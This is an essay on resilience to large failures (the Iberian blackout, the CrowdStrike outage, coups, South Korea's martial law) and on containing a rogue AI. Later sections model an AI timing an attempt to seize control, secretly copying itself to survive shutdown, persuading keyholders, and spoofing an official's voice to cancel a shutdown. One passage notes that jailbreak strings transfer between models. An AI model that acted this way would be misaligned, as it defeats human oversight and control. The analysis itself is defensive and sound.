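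During the previous half hour, the operators had noticed two episodes of unusual swings in the grid and had calmed them by reconnecting lines and reducing exports. These measures also raised the voltage. It stayed within its permitted range, but the increase helped cause another problem that the operators couldn't see.

Several standing defences then failed. Both countries had automatic load shedding, which disconnects customers when there is too little power. It worked as designed, but its designers had prepared for a shortage of generation. Bialek explains that it made the voltage even higher, because some of the equipment it disconnected had been holding the voltage down. (Leaving those customers connected would not have prevented the blackout, though.)

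Spain also had reactors, devices that lower the voltage, but only about 58 percent of their capacity was connected at 12:32. Staff had to connect the rest by hand and ran out of time. In France, about half of the reactors can connect automatically. Protective devices made matters worse by disconnecting some power stations at voltages the stations should have withstood.

Other cut-offs worked very well. Automatic protection opened the overhead lines between Spain and France before the collapse could spread, and apart from a small area of southern France, the rest of Europe was barely affected. Portugal's larger wind and solar plants help to control the voltage, which Spain's did not, and the country lost no generation until 12:33:18. Six seconds later it blacked out anyway, because it was still connected to Spain.

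Restoring power took much longer. The table combines a preliminary chronology by ENTSO-E (2025) with figures from Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025).

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| 12:43–12:44 | Power from France reaches northern Spain |
| 13:04 | The link between Morocco and Spain reopens |
| By about 13:30 | Several Spanish hydroelectric stations begin to restart |
| 16:11 and 17:26 | Two Portuguese stations restart after earlier failures |
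| 18:36 | The first line from Spain to Portugal reopens |
| 00:22 | Portugal's whole transmission grid is working |
| About 04:00 | Spain's whole transmission grid is working |
| 07:00 | Spain is meeting 99.95 percent of demand |

France could send Spain power within about ten minutes because its own grid was intact. Cutting all links between Spain and its neighbours would have protected them from its failure but also prevented them from helping, so the most useful kind of separation is one that people can quickly undo.

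A power station usually needs electricity from the grid to start. Only some stations can start without it, which is called a "black start". According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026), black-start attempts failed in six parts of Spain, including Galicia and Andalusia, which had to wait for power from neighbouring areas. Phone systems also failed at power stations and local distribution companies. The panel recommended realistic black-start tests and joint training at least every three years, and voice communications that work for 24 hours without public networks.

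### The CrowdStrike outage

The second accident began at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers, according to Silicon UK's *CrowdStrike Blames ‘Undetected Error’ For World’s Largest IT Outage* (2024). CrowdStrike withdrew the update 78 minutes later, but many computers that had already downloaded it crashed whenever they started, so they could not easily receive the corrected file. Some recovered after several restarts, but technicians had to repair others one at a time.

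Microsoft estimated that CrowdStrike's update hit 8.5 million devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, according to *IT Disruptions from CrowdStrike's Update* (Cho, Humphreys and colleagues, 2024), a report for the US Congress. Those devices included computers at airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency services. The insurance company Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the 500 largest American companies $5.4 billion (Pallardy, 2024, *What Did We Learn From CrowdStrike's Congressional Hearing?*).

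Macs and Linux computers were unaffected, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). This diversity protected society as a whole, but it did little to help an airline whose check-in desks all ran on Windows. An organisation benefits from diversity only if it has some unaffected machines or can borrow them.

Most airlines had recovered by the end of the weekend, but Delta had not. It cancelled more than 5,500 flights, by Cho and colleagues' count. On Monday 22 July it still cancelled at least 700, about two thirds of all cancellations worldwide that day. Delta said that its system for matching crews to flights could not keep up with the changes. Its planes and crews were in the wrong places, so it still had to move them after repairing the computers. On 25 July, six days after the update, CrowdStrike's chief executive reported that over 97 percent of the affected product's Windows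 installations were online again. According to SecurityWeek, some repairs took longer, although automatic recovery techniques had helped.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government, reports in *Cyber Resiliency* (2024) that federal agencies do not always plan for interruptions or test the plans they have. It attributes the outage to human error but compares it to the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders got into several federal networks through widely used management software. A trusted program with deep access to many organisations is convenient for defenders, but an attacker who compromises it can get into all of them at once.

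### One flaw in every supplier

Suppose 100 hospitals depend on AI, and any supplier has a 2 percent chance of failing in a given year. If all the hospitals use one supplier, there is a 2 percent chance that all 100 lose their AI that year. If five suppliers serve 20 hospitals each and fail independently, an average of two hospitals a year still lose their AI, the same as with one supplier. The chance that at least one supplier fails rises to 9.6 percent, but the chance that all five fail in the same year is 0.02⁵, or about three in a billion. When one supplier fails, the other 80 hospitals can take patients.

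Now add a 0.5 percent yearly chance that a flaw shared by every supplier takes them all down.

| Suppliers | At least one fails (no shared flaw) | All fail (no shared flaw) | All fail (with shared flaw) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 4% | 0.04% | 0.54% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 3 in a billion | 0.5% |
| 10 | 18% | Almost never | 0.5% |

The shared flaw makes all five suppliers more than a million times as likely to fail together. An estimate that treats the suppliers as independent leaves out this common-cause failure. Diversity is still worthwhile because it cuts the risk from 2.5 to 0.5 percent, but nearly all of that benefit comes from the second supplier. After that, the hospitals would gain more by finding and removing the shared flaw than by hiring more suppliers.

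Suppliers that share no flaw may still cause each other to fail. If one fails and its 20 hospitals switch to the other four suppliers, each of the four has 25 percent more work. If one of them can't handle the extra work, it fails too, leaving even more for the remaining three. The Spanish power stations disconnected one after another in a similar way.

The 0.5 percent is also the chance of an accident, and an attacker doesn't have to wait for one. Suppose attackers have a 10 percent chance of breaking into any given piece of software. If they have to break into five suppliers separately, they get into all five once in 100,000 attempts. If all five suppliers use the same login service, attackers can target that service and succeed one time in ten. They therefore have a good reason to look for a component that the defenders forgot was shared.

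Attackers also choose the timing. Five accidental supplier failures in one year would probably fall in different months, so some hospitals would be working throughout. Attackers could break into the five suppliers one by one, wait without doing any damage, and then disable them all in the same minute. Volt Typhoon kept its access to some American networks for at least five years, which would be long enough to prepare such an attack.

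### Dependence on a few AI models

Companies that use AI rely on very few suppliers. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic had 40 percent of the business market for language models, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent, for a combined 88 percent. The estimate relies on a survey of American companies, and Menlo may be tempted to overstate Anthropic's share, but the combined figure would have to be wrong by a lot to change the conclusion that a few suppliers dominate the market.

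A customer may not know which AI model its software depends on. Epic sells the records software that about two in five American hospitals use, and since 2023 it has built OpenAI's models into some of its features. If two hospitals buy different products from different companies but both products use the same model, a failure in that model could disable both.

Separate models may also share infrastructure. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites, made both ChatGPT and Claude unavailable to many users for around three hours. A firm that kept Claude as its backup for ChatGPT would have lost both. An oversized file, which Cloudflare's own systems had distributed automatically, caused the fault.

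Different models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got an answer wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If each question had four options and the errors were random, they would agree about a third of the time. More accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. These shared mistakes make it hard to treat the models as independent, though they don't prove that one attack could disable them all.

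In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues used open models to find strings of text that made those models ignore their safety training. Some of the same strings also worked on commercial models from several companies. Success rates varied greatly between companies, so using different suppliers did offer some protection.

In their 2026 reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor object that nonproliferation depends on a single chokepoint. But if hospitals, banks and power companies all defend themselves with the same few AI models, their defences will have a chokepoint too.

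The harm from a model's failure depends on what people rely on it for, and market share does not measure that. A company that uses Claude to polish its emails would hardly notice an outage, while a hospital that uses a little-known model to decide which patients to treat first might be in serious trouble. To measure dependence, a regulator would have to ask each essential service which models it uses, including those inside other companies' products, and how long it could work without them.

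### A second attack during the repairs

Neither Spain nor CrowdStrike's customers faced an attacker, and both had outside help. France and Morocco supplied Spain with power, and CrowdStrike and Microsoft gave customers repair tools. An attacker who had watched either recovery would know what to target next. At a congressional hearing on the CrowdStrike outage, subcommittee chairman Andrew Garbarino said that America's adversaries had assessed how the country responded and recovered. He added that the outage had been "ripe for exploitation by malicious cyber actors", according to the Office of Rep. Luttrell.

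In Spain, an attacker's obvious targets would be the lines from France and the few power stations that can start without outside power. A grid is also fragile while it restarts, because small areas run on their own with few stations to balance them. After an outage like CrowdStrike's, attackers could send out a fake repair tool. Even if they didn't, customers who knew an attacker had corrupted the last update would hesitate to install the next one, and checking it would prolong the outage.

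Suppose the AI systems at 100 hospitals all fail, and crews can restore ten hospitals a day. If the failure happens only once, all of them are working again by the tenth day. If an attacker can use the same flaw again every five days, the number working never gets above 50. The crews could spend the first five days closing the flaw. Every hospital would be without its AI during that time, but the crews would then finish for good on day 15. The fastest restart is best after an accident, but if an attacker is still active, it may be better to restart late, and the hospitals then need fallback and supplies for 15 days instead of ten.

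Stockpiles that are large enough for one disaster may therefore be too small for two. Some parts of Spain were without power for as long as 16 hours, so communications equipment with 24 hours of battery life would have been enough. Two such blackouts in a row would last 32 hours, and the equipment would fail during the second unless staff could recharge it in between. A hospital with three days of generator fuel would run out during the fifth blackout if nobody could deliver more.

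### Deterrence through survivability

A good defence might persuade an attacker not to strike at all. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959), the RAND strategist Albert Wohlstetter disputed the common belief that nuclear weapons on both sides would automatically prevent war. He argued that deterrence depended on the force that would survive a first strike, receive its orders, get through the enemy's defences and still destroy its targets. American bombers were concentrated at a few bases, and if a surprise attack could destroy most of them on the ground, having many bombers would not deter anyone.

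Suppose an attacker would gain 10 units by destroying the other side's whole force, but would lose 90 if enough of it survived to strike back. Attacking is worthwhile only if the chance of retaliation is below 10 percent. The defender therefore needs a good chance that enough bombers survive, which doesn't require a perfect shelter for every one. The United States later divided its nuclear weapons among bombers, underground missile silos and submarines, so an attacker would have had to destroy all three at once.

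Survivability also makes false alarms less dangerous. A country whose weapons would survive an attack can wait to find out whether a warning is real, rather than having to decide within minutes. Similarly, a hospital that works well without AI does not need to shut anything down at the first suspicious signal.

Nuclear deterrence depends mainly on punishment, and punishment works badly against terrorists. A government may not know who attacked it, or the attackers may have no territory to strike and expect to die anyway. Hospitals and power companies cannot retaliate, so they can only limit the damage an attack does. If a group could hope for no more than a one-hour blackout in one city, years of preparation would look like a waste.

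But the group might choose another target. The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found in 1993 that metal detectors at airports had reduced hijackings, but that some other attacks, such as assassinations, had then become more common. Similarly, protecting only the hospitals could lead attackers to target water companies instead. The group may also care more about fear and publicity than about physical damage, in which case even an attack that mostly fails might serve its purpose.

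Whether better standing defences deter an AI system depends on what it would lose by trying. In the earlier model of an AI that waits to seize control, with a hazard of 1, the AI acts after about ten months and succeeds a third of the time. Suppose better defences cut its chance of success at every moment to a third of what it was. The best time to act stays the same, because every moment has become worse by the same factor. An AI that expects its developers to replace it, and has no other way to achieve any of its goals, will still try, but it will now succeed only about 11 percent of the time.

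The outcome changes if the AI has something to lose. Suppose it could achieve 20 percent of its aims by cooperating, and a failed attempt to seize control would leave it with nothing. An AI that only maximised its expected result would make the attempt if its chance of success were 33 percent, but would cooperate if it were 11 percent. This assumes that the AI estimates its chances correctly and believes that its developers will keep their side of the deal. Promises and threats would not prevent an accident like the one in Spain.

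Survivability can also help an AI that turns against its developers. If the AI had secretly copied itself onto computers they didn't know about, the copies would survive when the developers shut down the original. The risk of a failed attempt would then deter the AI much less.

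## Whether seized control can be taken back

Standing defences can keep a hospital running after somebody seizes control of a country, but removing the usurper takes people who are still able to act. Human usurpers have always left some people able to act, because nobody can run a country alone, and people have defeated or reversed many seizures of power. AI might change this by doing the work a usurper now needs other people to do, or by seizing power itself.

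### Why some coups succeed

*Seizing Power*, by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, studies 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and draws on 300 hours of interviews with participants. About half of the attempts failed. According to a review in Lawfare, Singh compares three theories of coups. The first treats a coup as a battle, which the stronger side wins, and the second treats it as an election, in which soldiers back the side they prefer. Singh favours the third, which treats it as a coordination game, where each person's best choice depends on what they expect everyone else to do.

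An officer who hears of a coup in the middle of the night usually can't tell who is winning. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains that choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous. If he cares more about being on the winning side than about who governs, he will join the side he expects other officers to join.

Suppose a country has 100 commanders and ten of them start a coup. Each of the other 90 will join if he believes that at least 40 have already joined. If they know the true number, nobody joins and the coup fails. But if the plotters seize a television station and announce that 50 commanders are with them, and the other 90 believe them, all 90 join. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to a review of his book in Australian Outlook.

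Both sides in a coup therefore try to make their own victory look inevitable. In February 1981, Spanish civil guards took the parliament in Madrid hostage, and a general in Valencia sent tanks into the streets. About seven hours after the attack began, King Juan Carlos appeared on television in uniform and ordered the armed forces to defend the constitution. No other region joined the coup, and the general withdrew his tanks before morning.

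Rank matters for the same reason. Singh found that coups led by the most senior officers succeeded about two thirds of the time, and those led by the lowest ranks less than a third. A general can call other commanders to a meeting and tell them the outcome is settled, while a sergeant has to capture a radio station to get them to listen.

*Coups and regimes* lists 491 coup attempts since 1950, of which about half succeeded. The count comes from a widely used dataset by the political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne. The success rate varies widely between countries. Plotters succeeded in 9 of 13 attempts in Haiti, 11 of 23 in Bolivia and none of 13 in Venezuela.

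Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. A coup reversed within a week therefore counts as a failure, but one whose junta fell after a year counts as a success. The 50 percent figure covers only coups that somebody thought worth attempting, and the dataset leaves out self-coups, in which a sitting leader takes powers that belong to others.

### South Korea's six hours of martial law

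South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, made such an attempt in December 2024. He accused the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly, of paralysing the state.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 December, about 22:27 | Yoon declares martial law on television |
| 23:00 | A military decree bans all political activity, including the Assembly's, and puts the media under military control |
| About 23:50 | Special forces start landing at the Assembly by helicopter |
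| 4 December, about 00:35 | Soldiers break windows and enter the main building |
| About 01:00 | The 190 members present vote unanimously to demand an end to martial law |
| About 04:30 | Yoon announces that he is lifting it |

The constitution obliges the president to end martial law if a majority of all Assembly members demand it. The Assembly has 300 seats, so the members needed 151 votes. Police had blocked the gates, and some members climbed over the fence to get in. If the police had kept out 40 more members, the motion could not have passed.

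Several people in the chain of command slowed the operation. An officer who controlled the airspace over central Seoul held up the helicopters for about 40 minutes because nobody would tell him what they were for. The special forces commander testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag Assembly members out, and that he had not done so. Yoon denied giving the order, but the Constitutional Court, which removed him from office in April 2025, found that he had. The court attributed the Assembly's quick vote to the resistance of citizens and to soldiers and police who did their duties only passively.

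Phones, television and the internet kept working throughout. The opposition leader broadcast live from his car and asked people to come to the Assembly, where crowds obstructed the troops and parliamentary staff barricaded the doors with furniture. The leader of Yoon's own party condemned the declaration, and 18 of its members voted against martial law. So Yoon could not make his victory look inevitable, even with the advantage of acting from the top. The 151-vote rule also helped because it gave his opponents the same place to go and the same task once they arrived.

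The Assembly succeeded because people could refuse orders, meet, communicate and vote. But this is one case, and the president's plan was poor. A better-prepared president would have had troops at the gates before he went on television and would have cut the phone lines.

### Coups that need fewer people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, researchers at Forethought, argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could let people seize power without the cooperation of others. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. The executives of an AI company could make its systems secretly loyal to them, and this loyalty would go unnoticed when governments and armies bought the systems. Or a small group could have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking, persuasion and weapons design.

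In Seoul, an AI system in charge of the airspace might have cleared the helicopters immediately. Armed drones at the gates would not have hesitated to use force against a crowd unless someone had designed them to hesitate.

Automation also makes refusals less independent. Suppose a coup needs five military units, and each human commander independently has a 30 percent chance of refusing. The chance that all five obey is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent. If one AI model controls all five units and has a 30 percent chance of refusing, that chance rises to 70 percent. The model would need about an 83 percent chance of refusing to protect the country as well as the five commanders would.

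Davidson and his co-authors want developers and governments to agree on rules that forbid AI systems from helping with a coup, and to build systems that follow them. Independent auditors would look for secret loyalties, and strong security would stop insiders from tampering with a model. Developers would also have to tell outsiders what their systems can do and share the most powerful capabilities among several institutions, so that no small group has exclusive access to them.

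If the rules work, AI could make coups harder than they are now. A model that always refused to act against a parliament would be more reliable than a conscript, who might obey out of fear, and it would refuse in every military unit at once.

But somebody has to define a coup in advance. Yoon was the lawful president, and the constitution allowed him to declare martial law in a war or a comparable emergency. The soldiers had to decide that night whether to obey, and the Constitutional Court did not rule that he had broken the law until April. A simple rule against obstructing the legislature would have been enough in Seoul, but it would not stop a leader who already controlled the legislature and used it to abolish elections. A broader rule that let AI systems judge for themselves which orders were lawful would give those systems and the people who trained them a veto over an elected government.

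Another objection is that armies adopt new technology slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect of most institutions. A ruler whose drones could hold the capital would still need people to run the ports and power stations, and those people could strike. These are good reasons to doubt that AI could soon replace everyone whose refusal matters. But a coup may depend on only a few units for one night, so the danger could become serious before the army has automated everything.

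Sharing powerful capabilities also conflicts with nonproliferation. OpenAI's limits on Astra are meant to keep the model's cyber abilities from criminals, but they leave a few people with abilities everyone else lacks. Giving courts, legislatures and independent auditors access to the model would reduce that imbalance with less risk than releasing it to the public.

A commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that a human coup could make it very easy for misaligned AI to take power for itself. The plotters would have to trust their AI systems to carry out the seizure and couldn't easily use other people to keep them in check. If the systems handed over power as instructed, that would be some evidence that alignment had worked. If they didn't, the country would have to take control back from AI.

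### Containing an AI system and then removing it

People can persuade a usurper's soldiers to desert, but they may be unable to persuade copies of a misaligned AI to do the same. They can still attack what the AI runs on. Gruetzemacher lists five things an AI would need to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity. Where he thinks regaining control would be "extremely costly" but possible, responders would begin with what he calls containment, which means cutting the AI off from some or all of these.

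He proposes three levels of response. At the lowest, responders disrupt at most one data centre. At the next, they shut down groups of data centres and parts of the network. At the highest, they cut off electricity and factories, accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse. If an AI is actively resisting, officials would authorise each step and keep it in place until they had verified that it had worked. For accidents, he instead recommends automatic circuit-breakers designed to reset quickly.

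In his view, officials should use a containment measure only when an incident threatens roughly as much damage as the measure itself would cause. They will rarely be certain of the threat, so they also have to consider how likely it is. Suppose a shutdown would do 100 units of damage and always work, and an AI out of control would do 1,000. The shutdown is then worthwhile if the chance that the AI is out of control exceeds 10 percent. If stores of food and fuel reduced the damage from the shutdown to 20 units, the threshold would fall to 2 percent. If the shutdown worked only half the time, these thresholds would double to 20 and 4 percent.

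Preparing society for a shutdown therefore lets officials act earlier and on weaker evidence. Gruetzemacher adds that preparation makes the threat of a shutdown more credible, which might deter an AI planning to take control.

Containment doesn't remove the AI. If responders restored the network while a working copy remained, the incident could start again, and the AI might have learned from its first attempt. So they have to find and eliminate every copy before lifting containment, a step Gruetzemacher calls threat neutralisation.

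Finding every copy of an AI is very hard when there are many. Suppose an AI has hidden 100 copies of itself, and investigators have an independent 99 percent chance of finding each one. The chance that they find all 100 is only 37 percent. To be 95 percent sure of finding them all, they would need a 99.95 percent chance of finding each one. They would also probably not know how many copies there were.

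The surest remedy is to leave the affected networks off indefinitely or replace the equipment. Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would do either unless the damage were already close to threatening humanity's survival. He thinks people could begin to recover while a contained AI still existed, though recovery would be harder and less likely to succeed.

### RAND's three last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines what the United States could do if a dangerous AI had already spread around the world. Vermeer, who led RAND's earlier study of human extinction, told Vox that people suggest "wild options as viable possibilities" for stopping such an AI. According to the Vox article, models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run in several data centres, so shutting down one centre would not stop them.

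| Option | What it would cost society | How likely Vermeer thinks it is to work |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space, whose electromagnetic pulse damages electronics | Massive damage to power and communications, and a risk of nuclear war | Highly uncertain, and it may not be a viable option |
| Shutting down the global internet | Severe disruption to finance, public safety and infrastructure | Might slow the AI, but unlikely to be fully effective |
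| AI tools that compete with the rogue AI for computers or hunt it down | Less direct damage, but people might lose control of the tools as well | More likely than the others, but highly speculative |

The electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion would do most harm to the power grid, while large computers would be partly shielded by the buildings around them. In an extreme example from Vermeer, it takes about 150 explosions to cover a tenth of the world's land. Other nuclear powers might think they were under attack and retaliate. People might also need their own electricity and communications to fight the AI, so the pulse could hurt them more than it hurts the AI.

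The internet has no central switch. Engineers designed it to keep working when parts fail, and it has more than 1,000 exchange points and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disconnecting them all would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and private and satellite links would remain. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and responders would still have to find and remove it without using the internet to coordinate.

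An AI built to hunt down a rogue AI could have whole data centres to itself, while the rogue AI might have to steal its computing power. But the defending AI might be too limited to win if people kept it under tight control, and giving it enough freedom to win might let it go rogue too. Gruetzemacher thinks such tools would be more useful for removing a rogue AI after it is contained than for stopping it quickly.

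These results are discouraging, but they cover a narrow range of options. Vermeer examined only measures that the United States could take alone and at short notice, and that would reach the whole world. He left out local ones, such as cutting the power to particular data centres. He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable and that preventing such a crisis is therefore essential. He also thinks that countries that planned together beforehand would have better options.

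Gruetzemacher was one of the paper's peer reviewers and builds on RAND's research, so his framework is not independent support for it. He is more hopeful mainly because he considers what people could build before a crisis, while Vermeer considers what they could do with what already exists.

### Turning "impossible" into "extremely costly"

Gruetzemacher's boldest claim is that resilience can make recovery possible in some cases where it otherwise wouldn't be, though it would still require extreme sacrifices. Responders could not stop an AI that already had a decisive strategic advantage, but people might prevent it from gaining one by building systems that depend on physical or mathematical limits, which no amount of intelligence can overcome.

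One of his examples is a robot that stops working unless it regularly receives a cryptographic code from a site under human control. The robot's hardware would enforce this, so changing its software would not remove the requirement. In another example, every large power station has a manual shutdown mechanism that nobody can disable over a network.

Encryption gives real protection here. A random 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. A computer that tried a billion billion of them every second would need roughly 10⁵¹ years to find the right one. A smarter computer would guess no better if the key was truly random and the encryption had no flaw.

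But the AI could try to persuade the people who hold the key. If it needs to persuade three officials and has an independent 20 percent chance with each, its chance of persuading all three is 0.8 percent. If it is much better at persuasion and has a 90 percent chance with each, its chance of persuading all three is 73 percent. The mathematical limit is the same in both cases, but nobody has shown that persuasion has a comparable limit.

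Gruetzemacher accepts that human weaknesses would remain. He wants to close off the attacks that are certain to work, so that the AI has to rely on ones that might fail or reveal it. He also wants to regulate technologies that an AI could use as weapons, for example by monitoring equipment for genetic engineering. These measures would help even if imperfect. But his two examples assume that systems secure today would also resist a superintelligent AI. That is much of what he has to prove, since attackers usually exploit mistakes in how people build a system rather than its mathematics.

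People would also have to install the protections almost everywhere, because if 95 percent of robots had the authorisation hardware, an AI could look for the other 5 percent or build new ones without it. He considers resilience politically easier than a pause in AI development, but acknowledges that many of these measures may have little effect unless countries adopt them worldwide.

*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try*, a response to the RAND research on which Gruetzemacher relies, argues that successful hardening would protect people from misaligned AI and from a hostile state or a company that used an obedient superintelligence to take over. Even open models would then no longer threaten humanity's survival.

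Hardening a system protects it less against the people authorized to control it than against outside attackers. If every military robot needed new codes from the president's office to keep running, a president who planned a coup would control them all. The government could divide authority among five institutions and require any three to approve each new code. A president who controlled two would then need a third to keep the robots running, but the other three would all have to withhold approval to stop them.

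A shutdown could also help a usurper. In January 2011, the Egyptian government cut off almost all of the country's internet for about five days to suppress protests. The same power could slow the spread of a rogue AI, but in Seoul it would have made it harder for the Assembly's members to find each other and for citizens to follow the vote. Gruetzemacher warns that restoring the infrastructure would be inadequate if the recovery concentrated power. As a precaution, emergency shutdown powers could expire after a few days unless the legislature renewed them, and legislators could be given a way to meet without the network.

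Society also has to survive the shutdown. Gruetzemacher expects that cutting electricity and production could disrupt medicine, food and water for billions of people. The Iberian blackout lasted less than a day, but a search for hidden copies of an AI might take weeks. He reports that researchers have studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, but that no state has acted on their findings.

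Some losses of control have no obvious moment at which to order a shutdown. Gruetzemacher's framework also covers gradual disempowerment, but a circuit-breaker triggered by sudden change would never trip in that case. Even if the shutdown switch still worked, people would need enough agreement to use it and the skills to live without AI.

### What anyone has practised

RAND has tested how officials might make such decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior members of the US National Security Council. In the scenario, rogue AI agents had launched a global cyberattack, and the participants had to recommend a response to the president.

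They first wanted to know who was responsible. The responses they favoured to an attack by China were incompatible with those they favoured to an attack by terrorists or a rogue AI. In July 2026, Hugging Face likewise could not tell whose AI had attacked it. A government that misidentified the attacker could start a conflict with a country whose help it needed for the shutdown.

Many participants in the simulation described by Smith and colleagues thought current capabilities were insufficient. They thought that if a rogue AI really was behind the attack, it had already spread so far that an effective response might be nearly impossible. They asked for faster analysis of AI and cyberattacks, stronger infrastructure and a detailed plan made before a crisis. Because these judgements come from a simulation, they are more reliable evidence of what officials would lack than of what an AI could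 do.

Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, held a full-day exercise on AI scenarios with the think tank CIGI in spring 2025. Participants came from government, universities and business, and CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* calls the findings preliminary. In the United States, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA ran its first exercise on AI security incidents in June 2024 and published a guide to sharing information about them in January 2025. CISA's exercise and guide cover attacks on or through AI systems, which is a much smaller problem than taking back control from an AI system.

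Some separate parts of a response have had real tests.

| Part of a response | What people have done | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic circuit-breakers | US stock exchanges halted trading four times in March 2020 | Breakers for AI systems that interact across many industries |
| Switching off a model | OpenAI shut down the model behind the Hugging Face attack, ten days after an alarm | Switching off a model that resists or has copies elsewhere |
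| Cutting off a network | Egypt disconnected itself in 2011 | Cutting off many countries together |
| Restarting the power grid | Spain and Portugal did so in 2025 | Restarting it while an AI tries to interfere |
| Codes that keep robots under human control | Engineers use similar codes to protect other devices | Protecting most of the world's robots against a superhuman attacker |

None of these tests involved an opponent more capable than the responders. OpenAI also had control of the model that it shut down.

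Official plans mostly cover the steps before control is seized. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most advanced AI to report serious safety incidents to its emergency services office, including a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. Developers usually have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. These reports could help officials learn from small failures, but even the 24-hour deadline is much longer than the less than three hours South Korea's Assembly had to respond to martial law in 2024. Twelve AI companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues in the *International AI Safety Report*, but most efforts to manage AI risks are still voluntary.

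As of late 2026, no government appears to have published a tested plan for regaining control from an AI that has spread beyond its developer. Gruetzemacher notes that the US Department of Homeland Security is responsible for national resilience, but that the public can't tell whether its plans would work if the whole country lost critical infrastructure. Secret plans may exist and might be better than the public ones.

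Even a good secret plan to shut down AI could fail if the people who had to carry it out had never heard of it. Shutting down AI is a coordination problem like the one Singh describes, because if only one company switches off its data centres, it loses business while the AI keeps running elsewhere. An AI could also imitate an official's voice to cancel a shutdown order, or announce that the shutdown had already failed. Governments could reduce this risk by deciding in advance who may order a shutdown, and by giving data centres and power companies a way to check the order without the internet. They could then rehearse the shutdown with the staff who would carry it out.
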